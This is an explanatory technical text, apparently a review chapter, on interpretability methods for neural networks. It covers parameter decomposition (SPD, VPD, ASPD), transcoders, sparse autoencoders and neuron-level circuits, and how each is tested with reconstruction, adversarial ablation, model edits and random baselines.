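In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (November 2025), Christensen and Smith adapted SPD to language models. They gave the importance predictors access to other tokens, because a word's importance can depend on its position. In "Sat by the river bank, the bank manager", the second "bank" probably matters more for what follows, but a predictor given one token at a time might have to rate both the same. After checking the method on a toy transformer, they applied it to GPT-2 small.

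One experiment decomposed the model on only two sentences, "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". These needed 96 subcomponents in total. In the first MLP, two subcomponents were active only for parts of Bryant's name and one only for "Woods". Removing the directions for one athlete from the original weights made the model much less likely to name that athlete's sport, with little effect on the other sentence. For Bryant, removing one direction for each of his names had the largest effect. The edited model could still answer "Tiger Woods" when asked for the most famous athlete in golf, so the edit affected the link from athlete to sport but not the reverse.

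Training on so few sentences can use the spare subcomponents to build a new, smaller circuit that gives the right answers in a different way from the original. Christensen and Smith tried to prevent this by replacing only a random subset of layers at a time, so the new parts had to work alongside original ones. Their evidence that the result reflects the original model comes mainly from ablations.

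Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026) point out in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* that a few prompts use only a small part of what a matrix can do, so decomposing it on those prompts alone doesn't determine how the subcomponents behave on other text. When they ran standard parameter decomposition on just two prompts, in a model about the size of GPT-2 small, removing any of the resulting subcomponents badly harmed the model's performance on other text.

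### Four aims and their loss terms

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, April 2026) extended the approach to a whole language model. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the most damaging ablations, because random ablations can miss the worst combinations. An optimiser adjusts the strengths of the supposedly unneeded subcomponents to change the output as much as possible.

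| Aim | What it requires | Term in the training loss |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness to the weights | The subcomponents add up to the original matrix | Average squared entry of Δ = *W* − Σᵢ **U**ᵢ**V**ᵢᵀ |
| Minimality | Each input needs few subcomponents | Σᵢ *g*ᵢᵖ, averaged over all tokens |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The output stays the same whichever unneeded subcomponents are removed | Difference between the original output and the output after ablation, once with random strengths and once with adversarial ones |
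| Simplicity | Each subcomponent does as little as possible | Σᵢ *s*ᵢ log₂(1 + *s*ᵢ), where *s*ᵢ is the sum of *g*ᵢᵖ over a batch of text, divided by the number of tokens |

The remainder Δ makes the sum exact. VPD treats Δ as unneeded, and the ablations may remove it at any time, so it can't hold anything the model relies on. The exponent *p* falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the minimality term closer to a count of the needed subcomponents.

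SPD relied on the rank-one form to keep subcomponents simple, but a rank-one matrix can still combine two meanings. If the second toy neuron had weights (2, 2, 2, 2), a single subcomponent with **V** = (1, 1, 1, 1) and **U** = (1, 2) would cover both dogs and violins. Minimality would not favor splitting it, because each patch would need one subcomponent either way.

The simplicity term favors separate subcomponents over a shared one, because it grows slightly faster than the number of tokens on which a subcomponent is needed. Suppose a batch contains 64 dogs and 64 violins, never together. A shared subcomponent is needed on 128 tokens (*s* = 128), so its penalty is 128 × log₂(129), or about 897, before dividing by the number of tokens. Two separate subcomponents have a total penalty of 2 × 64 × log₂(65), or about 771. Bushnaq and colleagues justify this form by the precision needed to store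 frequently used subcomponents, but they chose it largely by trial and error and are not confident that it is the best choice.

### Ten thousand parts of a language model

The decomposed model has 67 million parameters and four layers, each with 3,072 neurons. Its 24 weight matrices, not counting those that convert tokens to and from vectors, started with 38,912 subcomponents in total. By the end of training, only 9,972 had an average causal importance above one millionth. The model needed an average of 205 subcomponents at each token, about 2% of those 9,972.

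An auxiliary transformer takes the inputs to all 24 matrices and predicts how important each subcomponent is. Its stated dimensions imply about 540 million weights, roughly eight times as many as the language model. The list of subcomponents that matter on an input therefore comes from a large network that nobody has interpreted, though the ablations test its predictions.

Bushnaq and colleagues distinguish a subcomponent's causal importance, which indicates whether it affects the output, from its activation, which is **V**ᵢ · **x** multiplied by the length of **U**ᵢ. Under superposition, a subcomponent usually has some activation even when its concept is absent, so each neuron receives small contributions from many subcomponents.

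One subcomponent that feeds the neurons of the third layer is important mainly on verbs. In "I'd like to do something like this", its importance followed grammatical role rather than spelling. It was 1 on "do" and the first "like", which are verbs, but 0 on the second "like", a preposition, where the subcomponent's activation was also much lower.

A subcomponent can also have high activation without being important. Another subcomponent, in the second layer's attention, has high activation on most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it is usually important only after words such as "it" or "there", as in "there is". It affects attention only if a matching subcomponent is active on an earlier word, so otherwise its high activation has little effect on the output.

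Bushnaq and colleagues measured how interpretable the subcomponents are using intruder detection, with a language model as judge and causal importance in place of activation. Scores rose sharply when they ignored importance values below 0.1. With that threshold, the subcomponents scored about as well as transcoders trained in the usual way, layer by layer, and better than transcoders trained on the model's final output. They argue that the threshold is justified because dropping the small values hardly changes how well the subcomponents reproduce the model. Still, the result is evidence that subcomponents have recognisable meanings when they clearly matter, and weaker evidence about the many cases in which they matter slightly.

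### Extra capacity and feature splitting

Bushnaq and colleagues tested whether VPD is prone to the feature splitting found in sparse autoencoders by training it with half, one, two and four times the original number of subcomponents. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, with about the same sparsity and reconstruction. This count includes only subcomponents active at least once per million tokens, so it is lower than the 9,972 above. When the dictionary size of transcoders increased from about 4,000 to 32,000 latents, the number of latents in use grew almost in proportion.

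The ablations discourage unnecessary splitting. Suppose VPD had two full-strength copies of the dog subcomponent, one marked as important for spaniels and the other for poodles. On a spaniel patch, the poodle copy would count as unneeded, so an ablation could leave it at any strength. Neuron 1 might then receive 6 instead of 3, and the output would be wrong. A transcoder can keep separate spaniel and poodle latents because its encoder switches the poodle latent off on spaniel patches.

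In a second test, Bushnaq and colleagues compared the output directions found by smaller and larger versions of each method. In the smaller per-layer transcoder, 57% of latents had more than one close match in the larger one, which suggests that they had split. Only 2.7% of the subcomponents in the smallest VPD run had more than one match in the largest run.

The second test is weaker evidence than it seems, because VPD also finds different subcomponents when training starts from different random values. For each subcomponent in one run, the researchers found the most similar one in another. The average cosine similarity between these pairs was 0.48 for **U** and 0.52 for **V**, compared with about 0.13 before training. Transcoders trained layer by layer reached 0.81. Some VPD subcomponents may therefore lack a second match in the larger run because they have no close match there.

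Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions, so VPD may not have found a unique set of subcomponents even when the number in use is stable. They also report that too weak a simplicity penalty tends to give fewer subcomponents with more meanings each, and that too strong a minimality penalty makes the decomposition collapse. In VPD, the dictionary's size no longer determines how finely the network is divided, but the penalties still affect it.

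### One behaviour across several attention heads

Parameter decomposition applies to attention as well as to neurons. An attention layer contains several heads, each of which compares a query from the current token with a key from each earlier token to determine how much information to take from it. Weight matrices produce the queries and keys, so VPD can split these matrices. A single subcomponent can extend across all the heads in a layer.

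The model's second attention layer has six heads. One places about 60% of its attention on the previous token, so researchers would normally call it a previous-token head, but several others also attend strongly to recent tokens. VPD found a query subcomponent that is important on 97% of tokens and a key subcomponent that is important on almost 100%. Both have substantial weights in more than one head, and together they raise attention to nearby tokens much more than to distant ones.

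An ablation supported this explanation. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the query subcomponent, attention to recent tokens dropped sharply in every head that had shown it. Removing any other query subcomponent in the layer had no visible effect on this pattern. The behaviour was spread across heads, so studying only the best-known one would have revealed just part of it.

The heads mostly read from different directions in the residual stream, so they do not seem to be redundant copies and may carry different information forward from the recent tokens. The researchers describe this evidence as weak.

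### Decomposing part of a model

Scale is still the main practical limit. VPD needs repeated runs of the whole network, a large importance predictor and careful tuning, and its 67-million-parameter model is tiny by current standards. Vigouroux and Sharkey reduced the computation required by decomposing only the parts used for a chosen set of inputs. Everything else stays in a catch-all matrix, which must be removable on the chosen inputs but remains in place on other text. Training on both the chosen inputs and other text also limits the side effects they found when using only two prompts.

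They applied this to the same four-layer model, with CSS (the code that controls the appearance of web pages) as the chosen text. The run took about 7% of the computation of the full VPD run and found 1,638 subcomponents. Using only these, the model predicted CSS roughly as well as before, but its predictions for English and other programming languages became far worse. One subcomponent was active on indentation in CSS but not in Python.

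Next, Vigouroux and Sharkey decomposed a model three times as deep on two lines of Python, "import numpy as" and "import pandas as", which normally continue with "np" and "pd". This gave 248 subcomponents, some specific to one line and some shared. They swapped the output directions of two pairs of line-specific subcomponents. The model then completed the numpy line with "pd" and the pandas line with "np", while its predictions on most other text hardly changed. The training had not aimed at such swaps, so this is good evidence that the subcomponents carry those associations.

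Vigouroux and Sharkey acknowledge that short memorised phrases are an easy case, and warn that a network may perform one task in several redundant ways. If a decomposition needs only one of these ways to reproduce the output, it could leave the others in the catch-all matrix, giving researchers an incomplete list of a neuron's meanings.

### Using activations to guide the split

*Weights Read and Write Features* (Cao, Pruinelli and Thai, 2026) combines parameter decomposition with a sparse autoencoder. Its method, activation-supported parameter decomposition (ASPD), learns a sparse list of latents for the residual stream and pairs each one with a rank-one subcomponent of a weight matrix. The subcomponent is active only when its latent is. ASPD trains the subcomponents to reproduce the output of the matrix they come from, whereas VPD evaluates a subcomponent by the model's final output, which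 may be many layers away.

Under this scheme, transcoders are a special case of parameter decomposition. In a transcoder, the same encoder weights determine when a latent is active and what it reads from the input. In ASPD, these can differ because the latent determines when the subcomponent is active, while **V** determines what it reads.

Cao and colleagues compared the methods on one matrix from each of three models. The table gives the share of trials in which a language model found the intruder. Random guessing would find it in 20% of trials.

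| Matrix | ASPD | Transcoder | VPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small, into the first MLP's neurons | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 2B, out of a middle MLP's neurons | 62% | 29% | 20% |
| Qwen3 8B, output of an attention layer | 57% | 60% | 22% |

VPD scored close to chance on the two larger models, though its scores were competitive in the study by Bushnaq and colleagues. Ignoring low importance values did not fix this. The weak training signal from a distant output may be part of the reason, but training VPD with ASPD's local signal raised its scores only to 25% and 24%. Bushnaq and colleagues also warn that VPD usually needs extensive tuning for each new model, so another group's comparison could underrate it. At the least, VPD's success on a four-layer model doesn't yet extend to larger ones.

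ASPD lacks some of the advantages of parameter decomposition. Cao and colleagues do not require the subcomponents to add up to the original matrix, and they omit VPD's ablation tests because these had mixed or harmful effects. A neuron's shares therefore match its pre-activation only approximately, and only on inputs like those used in training. Since a sparse encoder determines when each subcomponent is active, ASPD may also have the splitting and absorption found in sparse autoencoders.

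### Positive and negative roles

A subcomponent can do different things depending on the sign of its activation. Suppose a subcomponent has **V** = (1, 1, −1, −1). Its activation is proportional to 3 for the dog patch and −3 for the violin patch, so it pushes the same neurons in opposite directions. It is still a single rank-one matrix, and each patch needs it once. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of this in some VPD runs, where subcomponents took part in two unrelated computations, one for strongly positive activations and one for strongly negative ones. This was one of their reasons for adding the simplicity penalty.

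A subcomponent that is positive in some contexts and negative in others may still have only one meaning. According to its automatic label, one subcomponent in the final decomposition is positive on function words, such as "the", and negative on content words, which could be a single distinction. Other subcomponents remain mixed. One appears to respond both to female names and to a range of other contexts, many of them scientific, so splitting the weights has not completely removed polysemanticity.

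### What happens inside the neuron

Parameter decomposition explains how separate shares add up to a neuron's pre-activation, but not how the nonlinear function combines them. Suppose a ReLU neuron has a bias of −4 and receives a dog share of 3 and a violin share of 3. Either share alone gives a pre-activation of −1 and an output of 0, while both together give an output of 2. Because the output requires both shares, there is no natural way to divide it between dog and violin.

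If many subcomponents interacted at the same neurons in this way, we could learn little about what the layer computes from a list of them. Bushnaq and colleagues give a reason to expect fewer such interactions. A network that uses the same neurons for unrelated tasks would make mistakes if the tasks interfered with each other, so training should limit this interference.

They also roughly measured how much the subcomponents of the matrices that feed the neurons interact. For each pair, they multiplied a score for how much the two connect to the same neurons by a score for how often both are important and strongly active on the same token. In the first layer, most pairs scored far below a subcomponent's score with itself. Many of the exceptions were pairs within a group of subcomponents that tend to be important together, or involved a small set of subcomponents that interact with almost all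 the others. The second layer had many more interactions, which the researchers take as a possible sign that its decomposition went wrong.

The measure shows where subcomponents could interact at a neuron, but not what function the neuron computes from them or whether the result affects the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore call their account of the network's computation incomplete.

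## Testing the units against the network's computation

A unit can have a recognisable meaning even if it plays no part in the network's computation. To find out whether the network uses a unit, researchers compare it with the network's behaviour. In the simplest comparison they add the units back together, and in stricter ones they try to find cases where the explanation fails.

### Adding the parts back together

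Reconstruction is the weakest test. Even the arbitrary split of the toy neuron, which pairs fur with strings and snout with varnish, reproduces the neuron exactly on every input. When the units sum to the original neuron, we know that nothing is missing, but we have no reason to prefer one split to another.

Reconstruction is more informative when researchers switch off the parts that are supposed to be unimportant. Bushnaq and colleagues did this with the language model they had decomposed using VPD, then measured its loss, which is lower when the model predicts the next token better. They also looked up when the original model had reached the same loss during training.

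| Subcomponents in use | Loss | Share of the original's training needed to reach that loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The original model had reached 3.02 after only 8% of its training, so the rise from 2.71 to 3.02 means that most of what it learned later is missing from the shortest description. The model also does better with the unimportant subcomponents at random strengths than with all of them off, so together they contribute to its performance. When an earlier sparse autoencoder with 16 million latents replaced a single layer of GPT-4, the equivalent share of training was 10%. VPD decomposed every layer, but of a far smaller model, and the comparison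 also depends on how efficiently each model was trained.

A reconstruction may also be accurate only under the conditions used in training. Bushnaq and colleagues trained transcoders to reproduce the model's final output and then replaced all four MLPs with them. Transcoders trained on the original model's activations raised the loss by as little as 0.18 when tested on those activations. When each instead received activations altered by the transcoders before it, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5. Transcoders trained on altered activations did badly when given the original ones. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that these transcoders had learned to compensate for each other's errors, which the original MLPs don't need to do. VPD raised the loss by 0.32 to 0.42 under all the conditions they tried, so it was less accurate than the best transcoders but much more consistent.

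### One made-up part for every input

Even a decomposition that needs very few parts on each input can be worthless. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with an imaginary decomposition that has a separate component for every input in the dataset. Each component has whatever weights produce the right output on its input, and counts as important only on that input. One last component contains the difference between the original weights and the sum of all the other components, and never counts as important.

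This decomposition is just a lookup table, even though it reproduces every output, adds up exactly to the original weights and needs only one component per input. Someone who knew the network's outputs could construct it without knowing anything about how the network computes them, and it would not help with a new input.

The toy neuron illustrates the problem. Two dog patches, (2, 1, 0, 0) and (1, 2, 0, 0), both give it a pre-activation of 3. Component A, with weights (0, 3, 0, 0), gives 3 on the first patch, and component B, with weights (3, 0, 0, 0), gives 3 on the second. The remainder has weights (−2, −2, 1, 1), so the three add up to the neuron's weights, (1, 1, 1, 1). The table shows what happens on the first patch, where only A counts as important.

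| Components left in place | Pre-activation on the first patch |
|---|---|
| A | 3 |
| A, B and the remainder | 3 + 6 − 6 = 3 |
| A and B | 3 + 6 = 9 |
| A and the remainder | 3 − 6 = −3 |

The lookup table gives the right answer with all or none of the unimportant components removed, because B and the remainder cancel out. Removing only B or only the remainder makes it fail. VPD therefore requires that unimportant components be removable in any combination, which rules out the lookup table.

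The split into dog and violin units meets this requirement because the violin unit contributes nothing on either dog patch. The split that pairs fur with strings doesn't violate it either, but both of its units count as important on both dog and violin patches, so it still does worse on VPD's criterion of using few parts per input.

The requirement also lets researchers combine explanations. If one set of parts explains the first patch and another explains the second, a network containing both sets should handle both patches. Explanations based on the lookup table can't be combined this way, because components A and B together give 9 on each patch instead of 3.

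Researchers at Anthropic report something like this in the Transformer Circuits Thread. They write that transcoders can "shatter" a computation into very small pieces, and that theirs split addition into "lookup table" features. They warn that such pieces may represent a computation differently, and less efficiently, than the model does.

### Searching for the most damaging ablation

No one can test every combination of thousands of subcomponents, and testing random ones mostly measures the typical error. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore also tested the finished decomposition with the kind of adversarial search that VPD uses in training. They measured the change in the model's predictions as a divergence, which is zero if the predictions stay the same.

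| Steps of adversarial search | Divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For scale, a model that gave all 50,277 tokens in its vocabulary equal probability would have a divergence of at most about 11. After 20 steps the model's text is still partly sensible, but after 160 its predictions are far worse than uniform guessing. Some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore matter a great deal.

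The same kind of search can test an explanation of a single prediction. In one example, the text contains an opening angle bracket followed by "u , v", and the model gives the closing bracket a probability of 0.547. Bushnaq and colleagues looked for a small set of subcomponents that would predict the bracket with the others switched off, and found a set of 14. This set failed completely under adversarial ablation. When they included random and adversarial ablations in the search, they needed 158 subcomponents.

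The ordinary ablation test, which switches off everything outside the chosen set of subcomponents, can be misleading. In the original model, removing the subcomponents that write the second attention layer's output after "v" lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the set of 158 under the ordinary test left the probability close to 1. Someone using only that test would conclude that the attention layer was unnecessary. Under adversarial ablation, the probability fell to 0.021, close to the result in the original model.

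In another example, "The princess lost her crown," the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". With only six subcomponents active, the probability rises to 0.895, but under adversarial ablation it falls below 0.0005. According to Bushnaq and colleagues, the six are enough to promote "her" but do not suppress the pathways that favour other words. The rise to 0.895 is also a warning sign, because a faithful explanation should reproduce the model's uncertainty as well as its answer.

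### How much robustness to demand

A decomposition that correctly identifies the parts a network is using may still not score perfectly against an unlimited adversary. Under superposition, unused parts of the network add a little noise to the output, and this noise mostly cancels out. Suppose 100 unused subcomponents each shift an output by 0.1, half of them upwards and half downwards. Together they have no effect, but an adversary that removes only the downward ones shifts the output by 5.

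Bushnaq and colleagues limit this problem by making the adversary use the same strengths on a whole batch of text. A combination that exploits noise in one passage is unlikely to do much harm in the others. The divergence of 40.2 comes from a test that applied this restriction across 128 passages, so noise in individual passages probably doesn't explain all of it. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect a better method could be substantially more robust.

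The test may be too strict in another way, because it treats every subcomponent separately. If two subcomponents belong to the same mechanism, the adversary can remove one and leave the other, which no one studying the whole mechanism would do.

Bushnaq and colleagues do not have a precise answer for how much robustness is enough. They suggest considering the ablations that people are likely to perform. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology might remove the subcomponents that matter in biology texts and hope that the model's behavior on other texts is unaffected. That person is unlikely to accidentally choose a combination that takes hundreds of steps to find. This standard is sensible for editing a model, but it is less reassuring for someone who wants a complete list of what a neuron does, because each successful attack involves parts missing from the list.

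### Changing behaviour through a unit

Researchers can also test a unit by using it to change what the network does. If the unit has the proposed meaning, the change should affect behaviour related to that meaning and little else. The NeuronLens erasures were tests of this kind, but they altered hundreds of coordinates at once.

Bağcı and colleagues used DUNE's subunits to remove objects from the captions that LLaVA-OneVision, a model that answers questions about images, writes for photographs. To remove a cake, they first asked the model whether the image contained one and measured how much each subunit pushed the answer towards "yes" rather than "no". They then set the most influential subunits to

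−*s* × *a*ₘₐₓ,

where *a*ₘₐₓ is the subunit's maximum activation and *s* sets the strength of the intervention. A successful edit removed the cake from the caption and kept everything else that the original caption mentioned.

At several rates of removal, editing DUNE's subunits preserved more of the other content than editing the original neurons or the latents of four sparse autoencoders. The comparison with whole neurons matters most because it suggests that the split separated cakes from other things the same neurons respond to. Writing a caption is also a different task from answering the yes-or-no question used to choose the subunits. However, the edit pushes a subunit to a large negative value that it may never normally reach, so the result shows that the subunits are useful for controlling the model's output but is weaker evidence of how the model uses them on ordinary images.

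Bushnaq and colleagues tried a similar test with a VPD subcomponent that is active on the first character of emoticons such as ":)". They wanted the model to complete every emoticon as a surprised face, ":o", without changing its predictions after colons in ordinary text. They kept the subcomponent's input direction **V** and replaced its output direction **U** with one that strongly promotes the letter "o".

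The manual edit worked, but fine-tuning on enough data worked better. Bushnaq and colleagues trained low-rank additions to the same weight matrix on either 10 or 947 examples. With 10 examples, fine-tuning caused fewer side effects than the manual edit on the 20 tokens before and after an emoticon, but more on text in general. With 947, it caused fewer side effects on both.

The setup of the comparison also somewhat favoured the manual edit. Bushnaq and colleagues chose emoticons because the model seemed to have a few subcomponents used only for them, and they measured success on the tokens where the edited subcomponent was important. But they also used that subcomponent to find the training examples for fine-tuning, so fine-tuning benefited from the decomposition too.

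The edit is good evidence that **V** detects emoticons, but it doesn't test what the subcomponent originally wrote, because it discards the original **U**. Vigouroux and Sharkey tested the output directions with swaps that made the model complete "import numpy as" with "pd".

### Networks with known answers

The tests so far can show that a decomposition is wrong, but not what the right one would be. To identify the right one, researchers need a network or dataset they built themselves. Tests of APD and SPD used toy models with known mechanisms. The methods recovered mechanisms that were spread over several neurons or layers, used features in superposition, or needed more than one dimension.

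SPD's random ablations were enough in many toy settings, but Bushnaq and colleagues found several problems when they applied them to language models. VPD adds the adversarial search to address these problems.

The results for sparse autoencoders are less encouraging, even on artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) created 3,200 features, each a random direction in a 100-dimensional space. Each artificial activation was the sum of about 20 of these features at varying strengths. They trained four types of autoencoder with settings that matched the data: 3,200 latents and a target of 20 active at a time. To measure recovery, they compared each true feature with the most similar latent.

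In the simpler version of the experiment, all features were equally common. The TopK autoencoder recovered 99.9% of them. The other three types (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka) recovered almost none, although they captured about 67% of the variation in the data. BatchTopK had a close match for 3 of the 3,200 features. Korznikov and colleagues think TopK succeeded because its strict limit on active latents allows fewer alternative solutions.

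In the more realistic version, some features were thousands of times as common as others. All four types captured about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others recovered only 7 to 9%. The features they found were almost all among the most common.

Every feature counts equally toward the low percentages, however rare it is. In the experiment, the most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all occurrences, while the rarest appear about three times in a million inputs. An autoencoder that finds only common features can therefore explain much of a layer's activity, but it would miss most of a neuron's rarer meanings. Methods based on the neuron's strongest inputs also tend to miss these meanings.

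The artificial features also occurred independently, unlike those in real networks. Korznikov and colleagues argue that correlated features would make the task harder. The near-perfect TopK result shows that recovery was possible in the simpler version, so the other autoencoders failed there because of their design or training, not because of a limitation of sparse dictionaries in general.

### Comparison with random units

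No one knows the true features of a real network, so Korznikov and colleagues used random baselines. They fixed parts of an autoencoder at random values and trained the rest. If a measure reflects what an autoencoder has learned about the network, these partly random versions should score much worse on it than a fully trained one.

One version, the soft-frozen decoder, started each latent with a random direction and limited how far training could move it, requiring a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with the starting direction. For autoencoders on the language model Gemma 2 2B, its results were close to those of normal training. Its interpretability score was 0.87, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder. This score measures how accurately a language model can predict whether a text activates a latent, given a description of that latent, and guessing would score 0.5. The soft-frozen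 version captured 79% of the variation in the activations, compared with 85% for the fully trained autoencoder. On a test of editing facts, such as the country a city belongs to, it scored 0.73 and the fully trained autoencoder scored 0.72.

Despite this restriction, a soft-frozen latent can learn a good deal about a feature. Suppose the latent starts at right angles to a true feature. It can move to a direction that has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and 0.6 with the feature, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in a space of this size would typically have a similarity of only about 0.02. The encoder, which determines when each latent is active, also trains normally.

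Fully frozen versions did worse on most measures. With the latents' directions fixed, the autoencoder captured 58% of the variation and scored 0.57 to 0.62 on editing facts. With a frozen encoder, only about 30% of latents had an interpretability score above 0.7. Still, the random directions did as well as trained ones when Korznikov and colleagues looked for the single latent that best detected a given concept, such as a news topic. Among more than 70,000 latents, some will match a concept by chance.

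These results weaken the case for judging a dictionary by its scores alone, but they don't show that its latents are meaningless. Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticising how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not autoencoders themselves. A method that clearly beats the random versions has better evidence in its favour. DUNE passed a simpler check of this kind, because dividing neurons by their contributions gave much more coherent units than dividing their weights at random.

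Another control trains the autoencoder as usual, but on a network with random weights. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* compares these autoencoders with ones for trained language models. In many settings, the two had similar scores for interpretability and reconstruction. An autoencoder can find latents with recognisable meanings in an untrained network because the network still gives similar activations to similar texts. Those meanings come from the text, so a high interpretability score is weak evidence about what a network has learned to compute.

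### Whether the same units appear again

If a method finds units that the network really has, repeating it should give similar units. Bağcı and colleagues ran each method three times on the same data and matched the units across runs. The average similarity between matched units was 91.66% for DUNE and 86.85% for the Archetypal autoencoder, which is designed to give stable results. The other autoencoders scored lower.

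This comparison favours DUNE to some extent. Each autoencoder started from different random weights, while DUNE has no random starting point, so its repeated runs tested only the consistency of its clustering. High consistency also doesn't guarantee coherent units. Principal component analysis scored 100% because it always gives the same answer for the same data, but its units were among the less coherent.

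The amount of training data also matters, as Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) found in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*. They trained autoencoders on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens, then looked for each latent's counterpart in an autoencoder trained on 500 million. They searched once using the encoder's weights and once using the decoder's. The table shows how often both searches chose the same counterpart in Gemma 2 2B, and how often that counterpart also had a cosine similarity above 0.7 for both sets of weights.

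| Autoencoder | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Close match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

With 25 or 50 million tokens, reconstruction was already very close to that of the full run, even though most latents still had no close match. When a latent has no close match, its counterpart can have a quite different meaning. In one such pair, the first latent was described as representing medical topics and the second as representing mathematical expressions and code.

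Runs with different starting weights might agree even less. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues describe have the same position in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same initial weights.

More data will not necessarily solve the problem. Ghosh and colleagues prove that the latents from smaller and larger samples become the same as the data grows, but only under several conditions. One is that all the best solutions to the training problem contain the same features. If several different dictionaries fit the network equally well, training can produce any of them, however much data it uses.

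Some of the disagreement may be harmless. Ghosh and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Gerasimov and colleagues, which found that the latents that change between runs contribute little to reconstruction and tend to lie in the same small subspaces each time. Two runs may therefore find the same plane but different axes within it, in which case only the plane, and not the meaning of each axis, would be a reliable finding.

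VPD's subcomponents also vary more between runs than the latents of transcoders trained layer by layer. The training objective may explain much of that difference. Bushnaq and colleagues found that transcoders trained on the model's final output, as VPD is, had an average similarity between runs of only 0.44, slightly below VPD's. They consider consistency desirable but less important than faithfulness. If a network has many equally faithful decompositions, as they suspect, a claim about one subcomponent needs its own evidence, such as an ablation, beyond the method's general success.

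### Whether neurons need splitting

Whole neurons easily pass some of these tests. They reproduce the network exactly, and they are the same every time because finding them requires no training. Using circuits of about 200 neurons that match verbs to their subjects in Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues challenged the view that neurons mix meanings and that explaining a behaviour would therefore take too many of them.

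They judged a circuit by how much more strongly the model favoured the correct verb form over the wrong one. If *m* is this difference, the circuit's faithfulness is

(*m*(circuit) − *m*(nothing)) / (*m*(model) − *m*(nothing)),

where *m*(circuit) is the result with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average, and *m*(nothing) is the result with all neurons set to their averages. If the full model has a difference of 4, the circuit alone 3.6 and the averages 0, the faithfulness is 0.9. Arora and colleagues also did the reverse, setting the circuit to its averages and keeping everything else. If the circuit contains everything that matters, this should destroy the behaviour. The 200 neurons did nearly perfectly on both measures.

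This is stronger evidence than the first measure alone, because a circuit that left out a backup mechanism would fail the second. But each measure uses only one pattern of ablation. The 14 subcomponents in the bracket example also worked when everything else was turned off, but failed under adversarial ablation. Arora and colleagues did not run an adversarial search on their neurons, so the circuit may also be missing neurons that normally suppress other answers.

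Arora and colleagues also tested whether individual neurons had the meanings that automatic descriptions gave them. To name the capital of the state containing Dallas, Llama has to get from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin. They found 257 neurons that contributed noticeably to the answer, picked out 23 with especially clear descriptions, and sorted these into six groups, including one for Texas and one for saying a capital. They then multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's answer in a way that fitted the group's supposed role. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state.

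Changing the strength of just one neuron from the group for saying a capital made the model answer with the state instead of the capital on most of 50 questions of this kind.

These neurons clearly play a part in the computation, and no one had to split them to discover this. Some are imprecise, though. Of the two neurons in the Dallas group, one responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. Questions about capitals, like the verb sentences, would rarely reveal a neuron's other meanings. If the neuron for saying a capital does something else in a recipe or a computer program, changing it would affect that too, and splitting it would help separate the two roles.

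Another option is to train networks whose neurons are easier to understand from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained language models in which most weights are zero, so each neuron has few connections. They explained some behaviours with circuits of individual neurons small enough to draw on a whiteboard. Such models are extremely expensive to train and run, and Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone will train the most capable models this way. They have also begun using sparse models to explain existing dense models, but those results are preliminary.
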